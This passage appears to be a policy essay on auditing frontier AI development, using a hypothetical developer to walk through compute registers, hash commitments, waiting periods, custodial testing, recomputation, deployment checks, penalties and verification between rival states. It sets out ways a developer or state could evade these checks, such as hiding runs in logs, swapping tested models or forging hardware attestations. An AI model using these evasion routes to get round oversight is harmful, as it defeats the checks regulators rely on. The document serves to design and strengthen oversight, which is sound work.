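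A hypothetical company, Marlow, illustrates how the steps would work. Marlow owns 60,000 H100s and plans to use 20,000 of them for 87 days to train a model with a trillion weights. At the usual working speed, the chips would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Step | Purpose | Main tool | Could a national regulator require it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Decide which models the rules apply to | Limits on compute and ability | Yes |
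| 2. Register | Know who has which chips and what they ran | Declarations, compared with sales and cloud records | Yes, for chips it knows about |
| 3. Commitments | Prevent anyone from swapping a checkpoint later | Hashes | Yes |
| 4. Waiting period | Leave time for tests before the company uses the model | Filing dates and work logs | Yes, though the company writes the logs |
| 5. Custody | Let testers use the weights but not take them | A locked room and isolated machines | Yes |
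| 6. Tests | Find out what this exact file can do | Existing evaluations | Yes, but a low score doesn't rule out an ability |
| 7. Training record | Confirm how the developer made the weights | Repeating random segments | Keeping the records, yes; repeating a frontier run, no |
| 8. Deployment check | Confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Hashes on servers, repeated answers | Hashes, yes; repeated answers, only as a pilot |
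| 9. Erasure | Leave no copies with the auditor | Destroying the drives | Yes |
| 10. Disputes | Tell faults from cheating | Agreed stages of investigation | Yes, after a trial to measure error rates |
| 11. Penalties and inspections | Make cheating a bad bet | Fines, bans and surprise visits | Yes, with new legislation |

### Which models should the rules cover?

Marlow's run is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below California's of 10^26. A compute threshold lets Marlow know before the run starts whether the rules apply, but it goes out of date as training methods improve.

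A trigger based on capability would adjust automatically as models improve. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that the rules cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to go through the procedure. A developer could not avoid the rules by improving its models in small steps, because the gains would add up until a checkpoint crossed the threshold. Harmless models would be exempt under an absolute minimum capability level, and a developer that wrongly claimed this exemption would face a penalty.

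But nobody can apply such a trigger before training begins, and someone has to decide what "substantially" means. The developer would also do most of the measuring and has an incentive to do it badly.

The two triggers work better together if each carries duties of a suitable cost. A law could require developers to register every run above 10^24 FLOP and file hashes, which is cheap, and reserve expensive testing in custody for models that cross the ability trigger. It could also require a company with thousands of AI chips to register all its larger runs, even those below 10^24 FLOP, since a company at the frontier will probably still need many chips after its individual runs have shrunk. A small firm with a very efficient method could still escape these rules, and that gap will widen as methods improve.

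The rules should also apply to any model that Marlow makes by fine-tuning or compressing a covered model, or by training a new model on a covered model's answers. Otherwise Marlow could have one version audited and use another.

Audit requirements should also apply well before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company's internal use of a powerful model can cause serious harm, and that even storing the weights creates a risk of theft. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release while development and internal use continue.

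Finally, the criteria that trigger an audit have to be public, because developers can't plan for an audit without knowing them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the US government has not released its framework for reviewing new models, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

### A register that has to add up

Before training, Marlow would register itself, its chips and the planned run. For the chips, it could use the confidential hardware inventory that Krawec adapted from nuclear inspections. No international body can demand such an inventory, but a national parliament can give a regulator that power.

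The nuclear agency uses its inventories to calculate a material balance, which can reveal that some material has gone missing. A regulator could do the same with chip-hours. Marlow's figures for one quarter might be:

| Chip-hours | Millions |
|---|---|
| Available (60,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 129.6 |
| Declared training run | 41.8 |
| Serving customers | 55.0 |
| Research experiments | 24.0 |
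| Repairs and idle time | 5.0 |
| Unexplained | 3.8 |

The unexplained 3% amounts to 3.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly a tenth of the declared run. The regulator would ask Marlow to account for those hours.

To fill in the other rows, the regulator needs a record of each job. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would include each job's chip-hours, type of work, user, chip type, model and data. Dean and Larsen think a 6% error is achievable for their own measure. If the same error applied to Marlow's total, it would amount to 7.8 million chip-hours, enough for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could therefore use the balance to rule out a second run as large as the declared one, but not a run just above the EU's threshold.

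A dishonest Marlow would probably record a secret run as "research experiments", a category whose 24 million chip-hours are enough for 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would then show no gap, so the auditor has to check a sample of individual entries as well as the sum.

### Filing the hashes

Before the run, Marlow sends the regulator hashes of its data, code, settings and random seed. During the run, it sends a hash of each checkpoint as it saves it. The regulator records when each hash arrives. The hashes of 10,000 checkpoints take up only 320 kilobytes.

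Cankaya lists a rule of this kind as one example of what states might agree on. Developers would commit to all checkpoints, their training data, and the software around the model, such as the programs that let it use tools. The software matters because a model with better tools can do things that the same weights could not do before.

The hashing tool exists and costs almost nothing to run, but the regulator first has to prescribe a standard file layout for the weights. During training, Marlow's weights are split across thousands of chips, and two engineers who save the same numbers in different orders get different hashes. Without a standard layout, honest companies will fail the check.

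### A waiting period before internal use

When the run ends on 1 March, Marlow's engineers will want to use the new model straight away, particularly to help build the next one. Under annawang's rule, once Marlow had given an auditor the checkpoint's hash, its staff would have to wait a set number of days, X, before using the checkpoint for anything except safety tests.

annawang would start with X at 10 and perhaps raise it to 90, since some problems take longer to appear, such as those that involve many copies of a model working together. Marlow could continue training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

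Similar ideas spread quickly in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the terms as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) proposes limiting companies to publicly released models for their internal research.

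| Proposal | Length of the wait | What the company may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the model internally, except for safety testing |
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | 14 days | Use it for research on making future models more capable |
| Amodei's outline of a law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use it to make future frontier models more capable |
| Brinton | Until public release | Use it for internal research and development |

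Brinton's rule would be the easiest to check, because everyone can see which models are public. But it would give companies a reason to release models sooner, and it doesn't allow for a model that is too dangerous to release but useful for defence.

A wait of 10 or 14 days is too short for the tests it is meant to allow. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had access to GPT-5 for about that long before its release, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model at the time. For Marlow, X = 28 would mean waiting until 29 March.

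Critics have mostly attacked these rules for slowing AI down too little. Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. This is a good reason not to rely on waiting periods to slow AI development, but a much weaker objection to including one in an audit to give the testers time.

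The auditor checks that Marlow waited by searching the work logs for any job that used the model before 29 March. Dean and Larsen suggest this use of their logs. Marlow writes the logs, so the search would catch carelessness more reliably than fraud.

Several other questions remain open:

- Does a repair restart the clock? If testers find a flaw on 20 March and Marlow fixes it, the weights and the hash change. Restarting the wait would discourage Marlow from fixing anything. Not restarting it would let Marlow replace the tested model with an untested one and call the change a repair. annawang mentions the option of starting the wait from a "sufficiently similar" checkpoint, but someone has to define similar, and a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.
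- What counts as safety testing? An auditor may want to know how well the model does AI research, and the best test is to give it real research problems. Marlow could then keep the answers.
- What counts as further training? In reinforcement learning, Marlow chooses the tasks. It could choose tasks from its own research and collect useful results while the model is officially still in training.
- What happens if the tests go badly? A waiting period sets a date and not a pass mark.

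On the last question, Amodei would let the government block both releases and internal use if the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects disputed judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

### Where to keep the weights during the audit

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the conflict that arises when one party to an audit needs information that the other has good reason to hide. Marlow has spent a lot of money on its weights and will not want to send them to an auditor. The auditor also has a secret to protect, because it does not want Marlow to see the test questions.

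The simplest approach is for the auditor to inspect the weights at Marlow's data centre. Marlow provides a locked room there with four servers of eight H100s each. Together they have 2.56 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the two-terabyte model with some space left to run it. The servers are not connected to any network. Marlow loads the weights, and the auditor hashes them and compares the result with the hash on file.

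Each side could suspect the other of tampering with the servers, because Marlow might want them to give harmless answers and a dishonest auditor might want them to leak. The two parties could therefore buy eight identical servers, draw lots for the four they will use, and let either side take the remaining four apart.

Guards would record every drive that enters the room and let none out. At least two people would be present at all times, and the testers would not have administrator rights on the machines. Only a written report would leave the room, in an agreed format and after both sides had read it. If each report is limited to ten megabytes, it would take 200,000 of them to smuggle the weights out. Even a short report can reveal a trade secret, so Marlow would read it before it leaves. Marlow should be able to ask for the removal of technical details but not of findings, and the regulator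 should see the unedited version.

A regulator could require all of this now. Secure enclaves may eventually let auditors do the same work remotely, but the published audit prototype used a small model on ordinary processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

### Tests that belong to one file

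The same work lists three difficulties in testing another party's model: testing the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. The hash and the locked room largely address the first two but do not help with the third.

Suppose the regulator's limit on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is 40%. Marlow's model scores 4%, mainly because it refuses to answer. The auditor then fine-tunes a copy for two days to remove the refusals, and the score rises to 31%. On the certificate, the auditor would list the hash, the tests, the amount of fine-tuning and the 31% score, but would not call the model safe, because a better-equipped team might have reached 45%.

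If the auditor had reached 45%, the certificate would have been conclusive, since nobody can fake an ability that the model does not have. The regulator would then have to decide whether to block the model or accept it with restrictions, such as tighter protection of the weights.

### Repeating part of the training

The auditor would repeat 300 of the run's 10,000 segments, chosen at random, to check whether Marlow kept its promise to leave out certain data and whether the run took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A test result can't show either. If 1% of the record is false, repeating 300 segments gives a 95% chance of catching Marlow.

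The room's 32 chips are far too few for this. Repeating 3% of the run takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take them about four and a half years. A thousand chips could do it in 52 days. If the auditor only wanted to catch large frauds, it could repeat 29 segments and have the same chance of detection when 10% of the record is false. That would take a thousand chips about five days.

Marlow could lend the chips, but the auditor would have to secure a much larger space and make sure the chips return correct results. Nobody has carried out such a check on a frontier run, and no published scheme covers the reinforcement learning that Marlow did at the end of training. A law passed now could still require Marlow to keep its checkpoints and submit hashes of the attempts and scores from reinforcement learning, so that an auditor can examine these records once the methods exist.

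### Is Marlow still using the tested model?

On 29 March, Marlow starts using the model. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, observes that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one in use. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where each component normally has a published hash.

Marlow runs its model on 500 groups of chips. An inspector who arrives unannounced can choose 30 groups at random and hash the files loaded on them. If a tenth of the groups were running something else, the inspector would have a 96% chance of noticing.

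The auditor has to hash everything that affects the model's answers, because Marlow could leave the main file untouched and still change the model's behaviour with a small add-on, new instructions or a different tool. Marlow will probably also serve a compressed version of the model, whose hash differs from that of the tested file. The auditor should either test the compressed version too or watch Marlow make it.

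Matching hashes also show that nobody has trained these copies further, but they don't rule out Marlow training another copy elsewhere. To check for that, the regulator has to return to the chip-hour balance and, eventually, use sensors and network taps that nobody has yet installed at this scale. By repeating a sample of the model's answers, the regulator could detect a server that stores one file for inspection and uses another for customers. This method works in experiments, so a regulator could begin with a pilot at one site.

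### Destroying the auditor's copies

After the audit, the room contains the weights, the test questions and the fine-tuned copy. The fine-tuned copy is the most dangerous, because it has the model's knowledge without the refusals.

Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists, so the protocol has to prevent copying from the start rather than rely on deletion at the end. If no drive has left the room, destroying the drives in front of both parties is enough, since working memory loses its contents when the power is off. Destroying the drives costs little compared with the servers. Nobody has yet shown that remote proof of secure erasure works reliably on AI servers.

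Erasure makes later disagreements about the results harder to settle. Marlow should therefore have to keep the weights for several years, so that an auditor can reload the same file and check it against the hash. The auditor would keep the questions and a sealed record of the answers.

### One false alarm a day

Suppose the regulator runs 1,000 automatic checks a day on Marlow's logs and answers, and that each has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm by mistake:

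1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a day

That comes to 365 false alarms a year for a company that has done nothing wrong. Its chance of going a week without one is less than one in a thousand. The system would fail within a month if every alarm led to a public accusation.

Cankaya notes that a mismatch alone does not show its cause, which could be fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. But ignoring alarms could let cheating go unnoticed among the errors, so Cankaya wants the agreed investigation steps to end in a finding of either error or malice.

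The stages might look like this, if nine alarms in ten turn out to have an innocent explanation at each of the first two:

| Stage | Deadline | Alarms that reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check automatically on a different machine | One hour | 365 |
| Engineers from both sides examine the logs and hardware | One week | About 36 |
| Marlow opens the underlying data in the locked room, and inspectors may visit | One month | About 4 |
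| An independent panel makes a finding | Two months | Perhaps 1 |

The share of false alarms that repeating the check would clear up is the most uncertain figure. If errors were independent, two in a row would occur only about once in three years. But a software bug will usually produce the same wrong result again, so many false alarms would recur. Only a trial can show how many, and alarms during the trial should have no legal consequences.

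The panel also needs a rule for mismatches that nobody can explain. If Marlow has lost the data it committed to, the panel should treat that as a violation, because otherwise losing data would become the best defence. If Marlow has supplied everything and the mismatch remains, one unexplained case should lead to closer monitoring, not a penalty.

A cheat would have little room to hide among the false alarms. A normal month has about 30, and chance will seldom push the total above 46. If Marlow's total rose to 60, the regulator would have good reason to investigate, even if each alarm looked harmless.

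### Penalties and surprise visits

The less likely a company is to be caught, the larger the penalty has to be to deter it. If a secret run would give Marlow a lead worth $2 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion. If the chance is 80%, it only has to exceed $2.5 billion.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A ban on using or selling the model would therefore be a more credible threat than a fine, since it would take away what Marlow hoped to gain. Smaller penalties make sense for late filings and missing logs, which will be far more common than secret runs.

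Companies could also face claims for damages. Amodei argues that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If this protocol followed that principle, a certificate would be evidence that Marlow had been careful, but it would not protect the company from lawsuits.

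Inspectors would need to arrive quickly. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, Marlow could send a two-terabyte model to another site in 27 minutes, so an inspection with a day's notice would be useless for finding a forbidden model. A permanent on-site inspector would be better. Where that isn't possible, notice of an inspection should oblige the company to preserve all its network and access logs from that moment. Marlow could still move a file, but it would have to explain the transfer.

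### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Amodei's outline of a law would leave the testing to government agencies or organisations they license. Licensing controls who can do the work, but a company could still choose the most lenient licensed organisation.

A stronger arrangement would have the regulator assign each company a licensed auditor, change the assignment every few years and pay the auditors from a levy on all covered developers. The companies would still bear the cost, but none could reward or punish its own auditor.

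The levy has to be large enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators inside companies may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies they would examine. A regulator could split the job by having computer-security firms guard the room and check hashes, which takes no knowledge of AI, while the specialists concentrate on the tests.

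Embedded evaluators would be a useful addition to these visits. Someone who works at Marlow all year has a better idea of which models and records ought to exist than an auditor who comes for six weeks and sees what Marlow presents.

### An audit between rival states

If Marlow's home country wanted to convince a rival that its models complied with an agreement, most of the steps would remain, but the arrangements behind them would change.

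| | Domestic audit | Audit between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in the locked room | Ordinary servers, which the two sides choose by lot | Separate machines from each side, whose results have to agree |
| Inspectors | Staff of a licensed firm | A mixed team whose members watch each other |
| What the auditor may report | A full report to the regulator | Only answers to questions agreed in advance |
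| Search for hidden chips | Sales records, employees, police | Mostly intelligence |
| Response to a violation | Fines and bans | Suspending or leaving the agreement |

Cankaya assumes that each side will distrust any processor it did not make, even after inspecting it, so choosing servers at random is not enough here. Cankaya would therefore have both sides continuously monitor the building, including who enters, which devices they touch, the cabling, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. The verifier's sensors would send only an alarm.

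Disputes between states are also more dangerous, because no court has authority over both parties. Marlow's regulator can order the company to hand over more data, but a state can only ask its rival for it. The rival may refuse because it has broken the agreement, or because the data would reveal an unrelated military secret. The treaty itself would have to set out the stages of an investigation and limit how much either side can demand at each one.

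Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special verification hardware in the data centres and a mutually verified data centre for confidential calculations. Until then, rivals could exchange hashes and chip inventories and rehearse the procedure on an old model whose secrets no longer matter much. Lui notes that one published plan would begin by verifying inference and add training later. That order suits the current tools, because methods for repeating inference are more developed than methods for repeating training, but Lui warns against putting most of the effort into inference alone.

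## Why are the tools not ready, and how long would they take?

Marlow's regulator could start hashing files and guarding a room immediately, but it could not repeat a frontier training run or watch every cable. The table rates the main tools by their most advanced use so far. "In use" means people already rely on a tool for real decisions, whether or not those decisions involve AI. "Piloted" means somebody has tried it outside a laboratory, on working equipment or with real secrets at stake. The ratings assume a prover who mostly obeys the law. Against a hostile government, most of the technical tools would rate at least one level lower.

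| Tool | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | In use | Tang notes that operating systems publish hashes of their components |
| Whistleblower rewards | In use | Scher cites US payments of more than $2 billion |
| Inspectors on site | In use | Ansari rates them as available now |
| Audits inside secure enclaves | Piloted | Harack cites the trial by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic |
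| Location checks by signal timing | Piloted | Dorsey reports demonstrations on H100s |
| Repeating inference | Shown in a laboratory | Karvonen and colleagues' token test and Cankaya's exact repeats; a pilot is under construction |
| Telling training from inference | Shown in a laboratory | Two classifiers with 97% and 98% accuracy, on eight GPUs at most |
| Repeating training segments | Shown in a laboratory | Srivastava and colleagues' exact match, for models of up to 117 million parameters |
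| Memory wipes | Shown in a laboratory | Cankaya cites early tests, including one by Amodo |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Shown in a laboratory | VeriLoRA's fine-tuning steps; nobody has proved a frontier run |
| Network gateway | Designed only | Cankaya and colleagues give a design and estimate what a demonstration device would cost |
| Usage meters and guarantee processors | Designed only | Ansari finds no working prototypes |

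The table leaves out checks on large reinforcement learning runs, because nobody has published a complete design for one.

### The pilots so far

Amodo is building a recomputation pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Network taps capture the traffic, and the DiFR test checks whether the answers came from the declared model by comparing repeated tokens while allowing for rounding. The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes.

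The startup Lucid Computing wants to find out whether such equipment survives an attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. The system has to confirm where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. A small board starts up before the server, checks the server's firmware, and signs the power readings. Enclaves attest the model, and a programmable network card limits and records the traffic. Another device compares all this with a signed list of jobs.

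The institute's red team, whose job is to defeat the system, writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. The team will try to swap firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, route traffic through hidden channels and tamper with the hardware. Lucid and the institute will publish the results even if the system fails. The red team's independence is valuable because other tests have lacked it. In the classifier experiments, for example, the same people designed the disguises and the detector.

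Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. On 16 chips, that is less than two chips' work. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a consistent 10% underestimate could hide the work of 10,000 of them, enough for 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to a site of that size, and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

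Neither company's announcement includes results or a budget. Amodo described Lucid's testbed as operating in 2026, but with 18 months of work planned, full results are unlikely before the end of 2027.

Audits inside enclaves are further along. In the OpenMined trial, participants could inspect each other's code before it ran on their private data, and Harack thinks the same approach could work at scale today. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential computing, describes supporting a model audit for the think tank Pour Demain that used software hooks inside the model's layers. The hooks added only a few percentage points to the slowdown. Most of the rest came from running the model in a less optimised mode, which better software could partly avoid. Tinfoil concludes that even a simple version works "well enough". Although Tinfoil is assessing its own product, its conclusion suggests that auditors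 could do more inside an enclave than ask the model questions.

For network taps and recomputation, the engineering is further behind than the mathematics. Amodo has graded 17 pieces of work that this approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source project that reproduces the grades, lists only four as active, with memory wipes rated uncertain and the rest either not started or not on track. *Fides* offers software for seven of the 17, but it has been tested only on simulated chip activity. Six others are purely physical, such as installing taps, guarding the site and shielding it against leaks. Lucid, which cites the same grades, reports good progress on algorithms but little on turning them into installable systems.

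### Why so little has left the laboratory

The field has few people and little money. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months with some fairly cheap parts. Five engineers at an assumed $300,000 a year each would cost $750,000 for six months, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier data centre. In the system overview, Cankaya blames slow progress partly on a shortage of people and partly on the lack of a shared vision, which also makes hiring and fundraising harder.

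Some public money has arrived. The British agency ARIA supported the FlexHEG designs, and a government funds the institute that will attack Lucid's testbed. Further support has only been proposed. In July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. IFP, a think tank in Washington, makes more detailed requests. It wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, run shared testbeds, offer prizes and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends research programmes at the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

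Even with more money, engineers would have to guess what to build. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules and others only one. For example, a classifier that recognises training would help enforce a ban on training but not a ban on using certain data. Existing rules also create little demand for tools, because a developer that can satisfy a regulator with its own compute figure has no reason to buy a meter. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on such figures.

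Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly settled on a minimum first system, in which the prover declares its work and the verifier checks it with add-on devices and a small cluster that can send out very little data. In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which considers how to turn broad governance goals into claims that someone can check. They say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

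Tools must meet a much higher standard when the prover is a state. Cankaya plans for a government that works with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. Confidential computing may therefore be good enough for a regulator but not for a rival state. Capable people have to spend a long time trying to break a tool before anyone can know whether it meets the higher standard. According to Lucid, nobody has started doing this for recomputation.

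Secrecy makes such testing difficult. Frontier developers have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their main clusters, so most experiments use open models and a few chips. Governments also keep secret what their intelligence agencies can detect. Baker and colleagues did only unclassified research, which is partly why their list of open problems includes none for intelligence work.

Fear of spying can also keep raising the standard for verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a loop in which a state restricts inspectors to protect its secrets, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections. Better analysis software can make this worse because, besides helping inspectors detect violations, it helps them learn more from harmless-looking records.

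Daley would have a trusted panel run the most sensitive tests and publish its conclusions, with their uncertainty, but not the methods of attack. Lucid's more open approach seems better for a research testbed, since other engineers can learn from its failures. A system that protects a working military site would probably need Daley's approach.

Designing and producing new chips takes years, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Ansari adds that governments can impose rules on chip design only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. If other countries build their own factories, governments may lose this ability before the new safeguards are ready.

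Training methods may also change faster than the tools for checking them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists better algorithms and distributed training among the core difficulties. Daley points out that models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, with no new training run for a verifier to detect. Cankaya proposes recording all inputs and outputs and leaving the analysis to software, so that inspectors can check compliance with new rules without installing new equipment. This would help more with inference than with training, which produces far more internal traffic.

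### Six layers and several timetables

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reviewed the literature to work out what a complete verification system between states would need. They propose six layers:

1. Security features built into AI chips.
2. Taps that intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors such as power meters, combined with secure computers that repeat some of the declared work and check that the total adds up.
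4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence gathering.

A fully developed layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, with the others as backups. If three imperfect layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation and were independent, together they would catch it about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6^3). In practice, the figure would be lower, because a government that scares its staff out of whistleblowing has probably prepared them for interviews too.

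The last three layers need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. The first three depend on unsolved problems. For the chips, the verifier needs a way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. For the taps, an analyst has to show from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared work. For the sensors, the verifier needs tests that detect code or data designed to fool a partial repeat. In their summary, Baker and colleagues give no dates for solving these problems, but they expect that it will be possible to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress.

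Others do give times, though for quite different things:

| Source | What would be ready | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Checks for many kinds of agreement | Possibly very soon | Political will and some cooperation |
| Cankaya and colleagues | A demonstration gateway | A few months | Someone pays a small team |
| Lucid Computing | A small system that a red team has attacked | 18 months | The prototypes work |
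| Harack and colleagues | Checks on AI in data centres | A few years | Serious effort and major investment |
| Ansari | Supervision built into most AI chips | 5.5 to 8 years | Leading chip companies do the work |

The most optimistic estimate and the one by Harack and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies on inspectors and physical access where the technology isn't ready. Harack and colleagues also think some agreements need only existing hardware. Their estimate of a "few years" applies to a more demanding scheme that needs special verification hardware. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so two countries on friendlier terms might need less.

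The estimated costs are low. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, and that taps on the faster connections inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that means less than $1 million for the external taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones.

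Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, has a similar figure. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Plan A assumes that about 99% of the relevant computing is in large sites that their owners could declare. The other 1% could amount to 200,000 chips, and this spending would not help to find them.

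No one has installed a full system yet, so the actual costs of guards, spare parts and investigations may be quite different from these estimates.

### Old data centres or new chips?

Cankaya thinks verification has to work with chips that companies already own. An agreement might need it within weeks or months, and the system should add less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware. To meet these design targets, Cankaya would avoid any device that needs a new kind of chip and use parts with existing suppliers. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

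The case for new hardware is that a monitor built into a chip could record the chip's work more completely than any other tool, and in principle cover all of it. Cankaya would introduce network taps inside a data centre gradually and examine only random samples. Baker and colleagues expect built-in features to leave the smallest margin for error eventually, and they think the strongest network taps would also require redesigned equipment around the chips.

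Much of the disagreement is about whether it is easier to make the chips trustworthy or to secure the site physically. Cankaya's design relies on constant physical monitoring, which could be a huge job at a site with 100,000 chips. Lucid says the hardest parts of scaling up are the number of devices and the need to make sure each is properly installed. Amodo grades both tap installation and physical security as not on track.

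Fitting simple taps at the edge of a data centre could therefore realistically take weeks or months, once somebody has built and tested them. A full system that rival states would trust would probably take longer. Supervision built into chips probably could not be widespread before the early 2030s, so any agreement that needs technical checks before then will have to rely on equipment added to existing data centres.

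### What nuclear test research achieved

Amodo takes inspiration from the research that made it possible to monitor nuclear tests. In the late 1950s, seismologists often could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1959 the US defence research agency ARPA (now DARPA) began Project Vela to improve detection. Vela helped pay for a network of about 120 standard seismograph stations in some 60 countries, which also greatly advanced earthquake science. Vela also produced satellites to detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The first two were launched in October 1963, a week after a treaty banning such tests took effect.

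That treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley recounts that early in 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. Seismology still could not settle every doubtful case, so the two governments had to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

Joint trials came much later. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how to measure them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada, and Americans did the same at a Soviet test in what is now Kazakhstan. The Americans' preferred method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the wave showed how large the explosion was. The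 two sides then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after they signed it.

An AI version could start small. Engineers from both countries could attach their own devices to the same cluster, run a mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs, and see which ones each side detected. They could also measure how much secret information about the cluster each device revealed. Lucid's testbed will run some of these tests, but without a rival state taking part. Shih and colleagues discuss how the United States and China might develop verification tools that both trust. Daley suggests that separate national tests or unofficial exchanges could come first.

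In Daley's other example, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying a complete nuclear test ban, even though it could build on existing arms-control institutions. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, with the methods revised after each one.

Training runs also leave little for a distant instrument to measure, whereas a nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground that instruments in other countries can pick up. AI researchers therefore need access to the other side's equipment much earlier. A good seismometer also stays useful for decades because the way explosions shake the ground doesn't change, although someone can make an explosion harder to detect by setting it off in a large cavity.

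States may also be less willing to pay for AI verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) expected them to accept only less costly verification for AI because they gave AI security a relatively low priority, though it said this could change as the risks became more pressing. Daley sees a deeper difference in what each side might gain. Some nuclear agreements rested on each country's ability to destroy the other, but a government that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race may not want its rival to have any warning.

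The two governments that ran the 1988 experiment owned the bombs and the test sites, but a joint trial on frontier AI would need the consent of the companies that own the chips and the models.

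## Does the lack of verification tools block a pause agreement?

Many people who want to slow AI development say that the United States and China cannot agree to do so because neither could check what the other was doing. One way to test this claim is to ask when a government would find it worthwhile to cheat on a pause agreement.

Suppose the government secretly trains a forbidden model. If nobody finds out in time, it gains G. If the other side does find out in time, the government loses L, perhaps through sanctions or because its rival goes back to racing. If p is the chance of timely detection, then:

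expected gain from cheating = (1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating is therefore worthwhile unless p is greater than G ÷ (G + L). If G is 10 and L is 5, the chance of detection has to exceed 67%. If L is 40 instead, it has to exceed only 20%.

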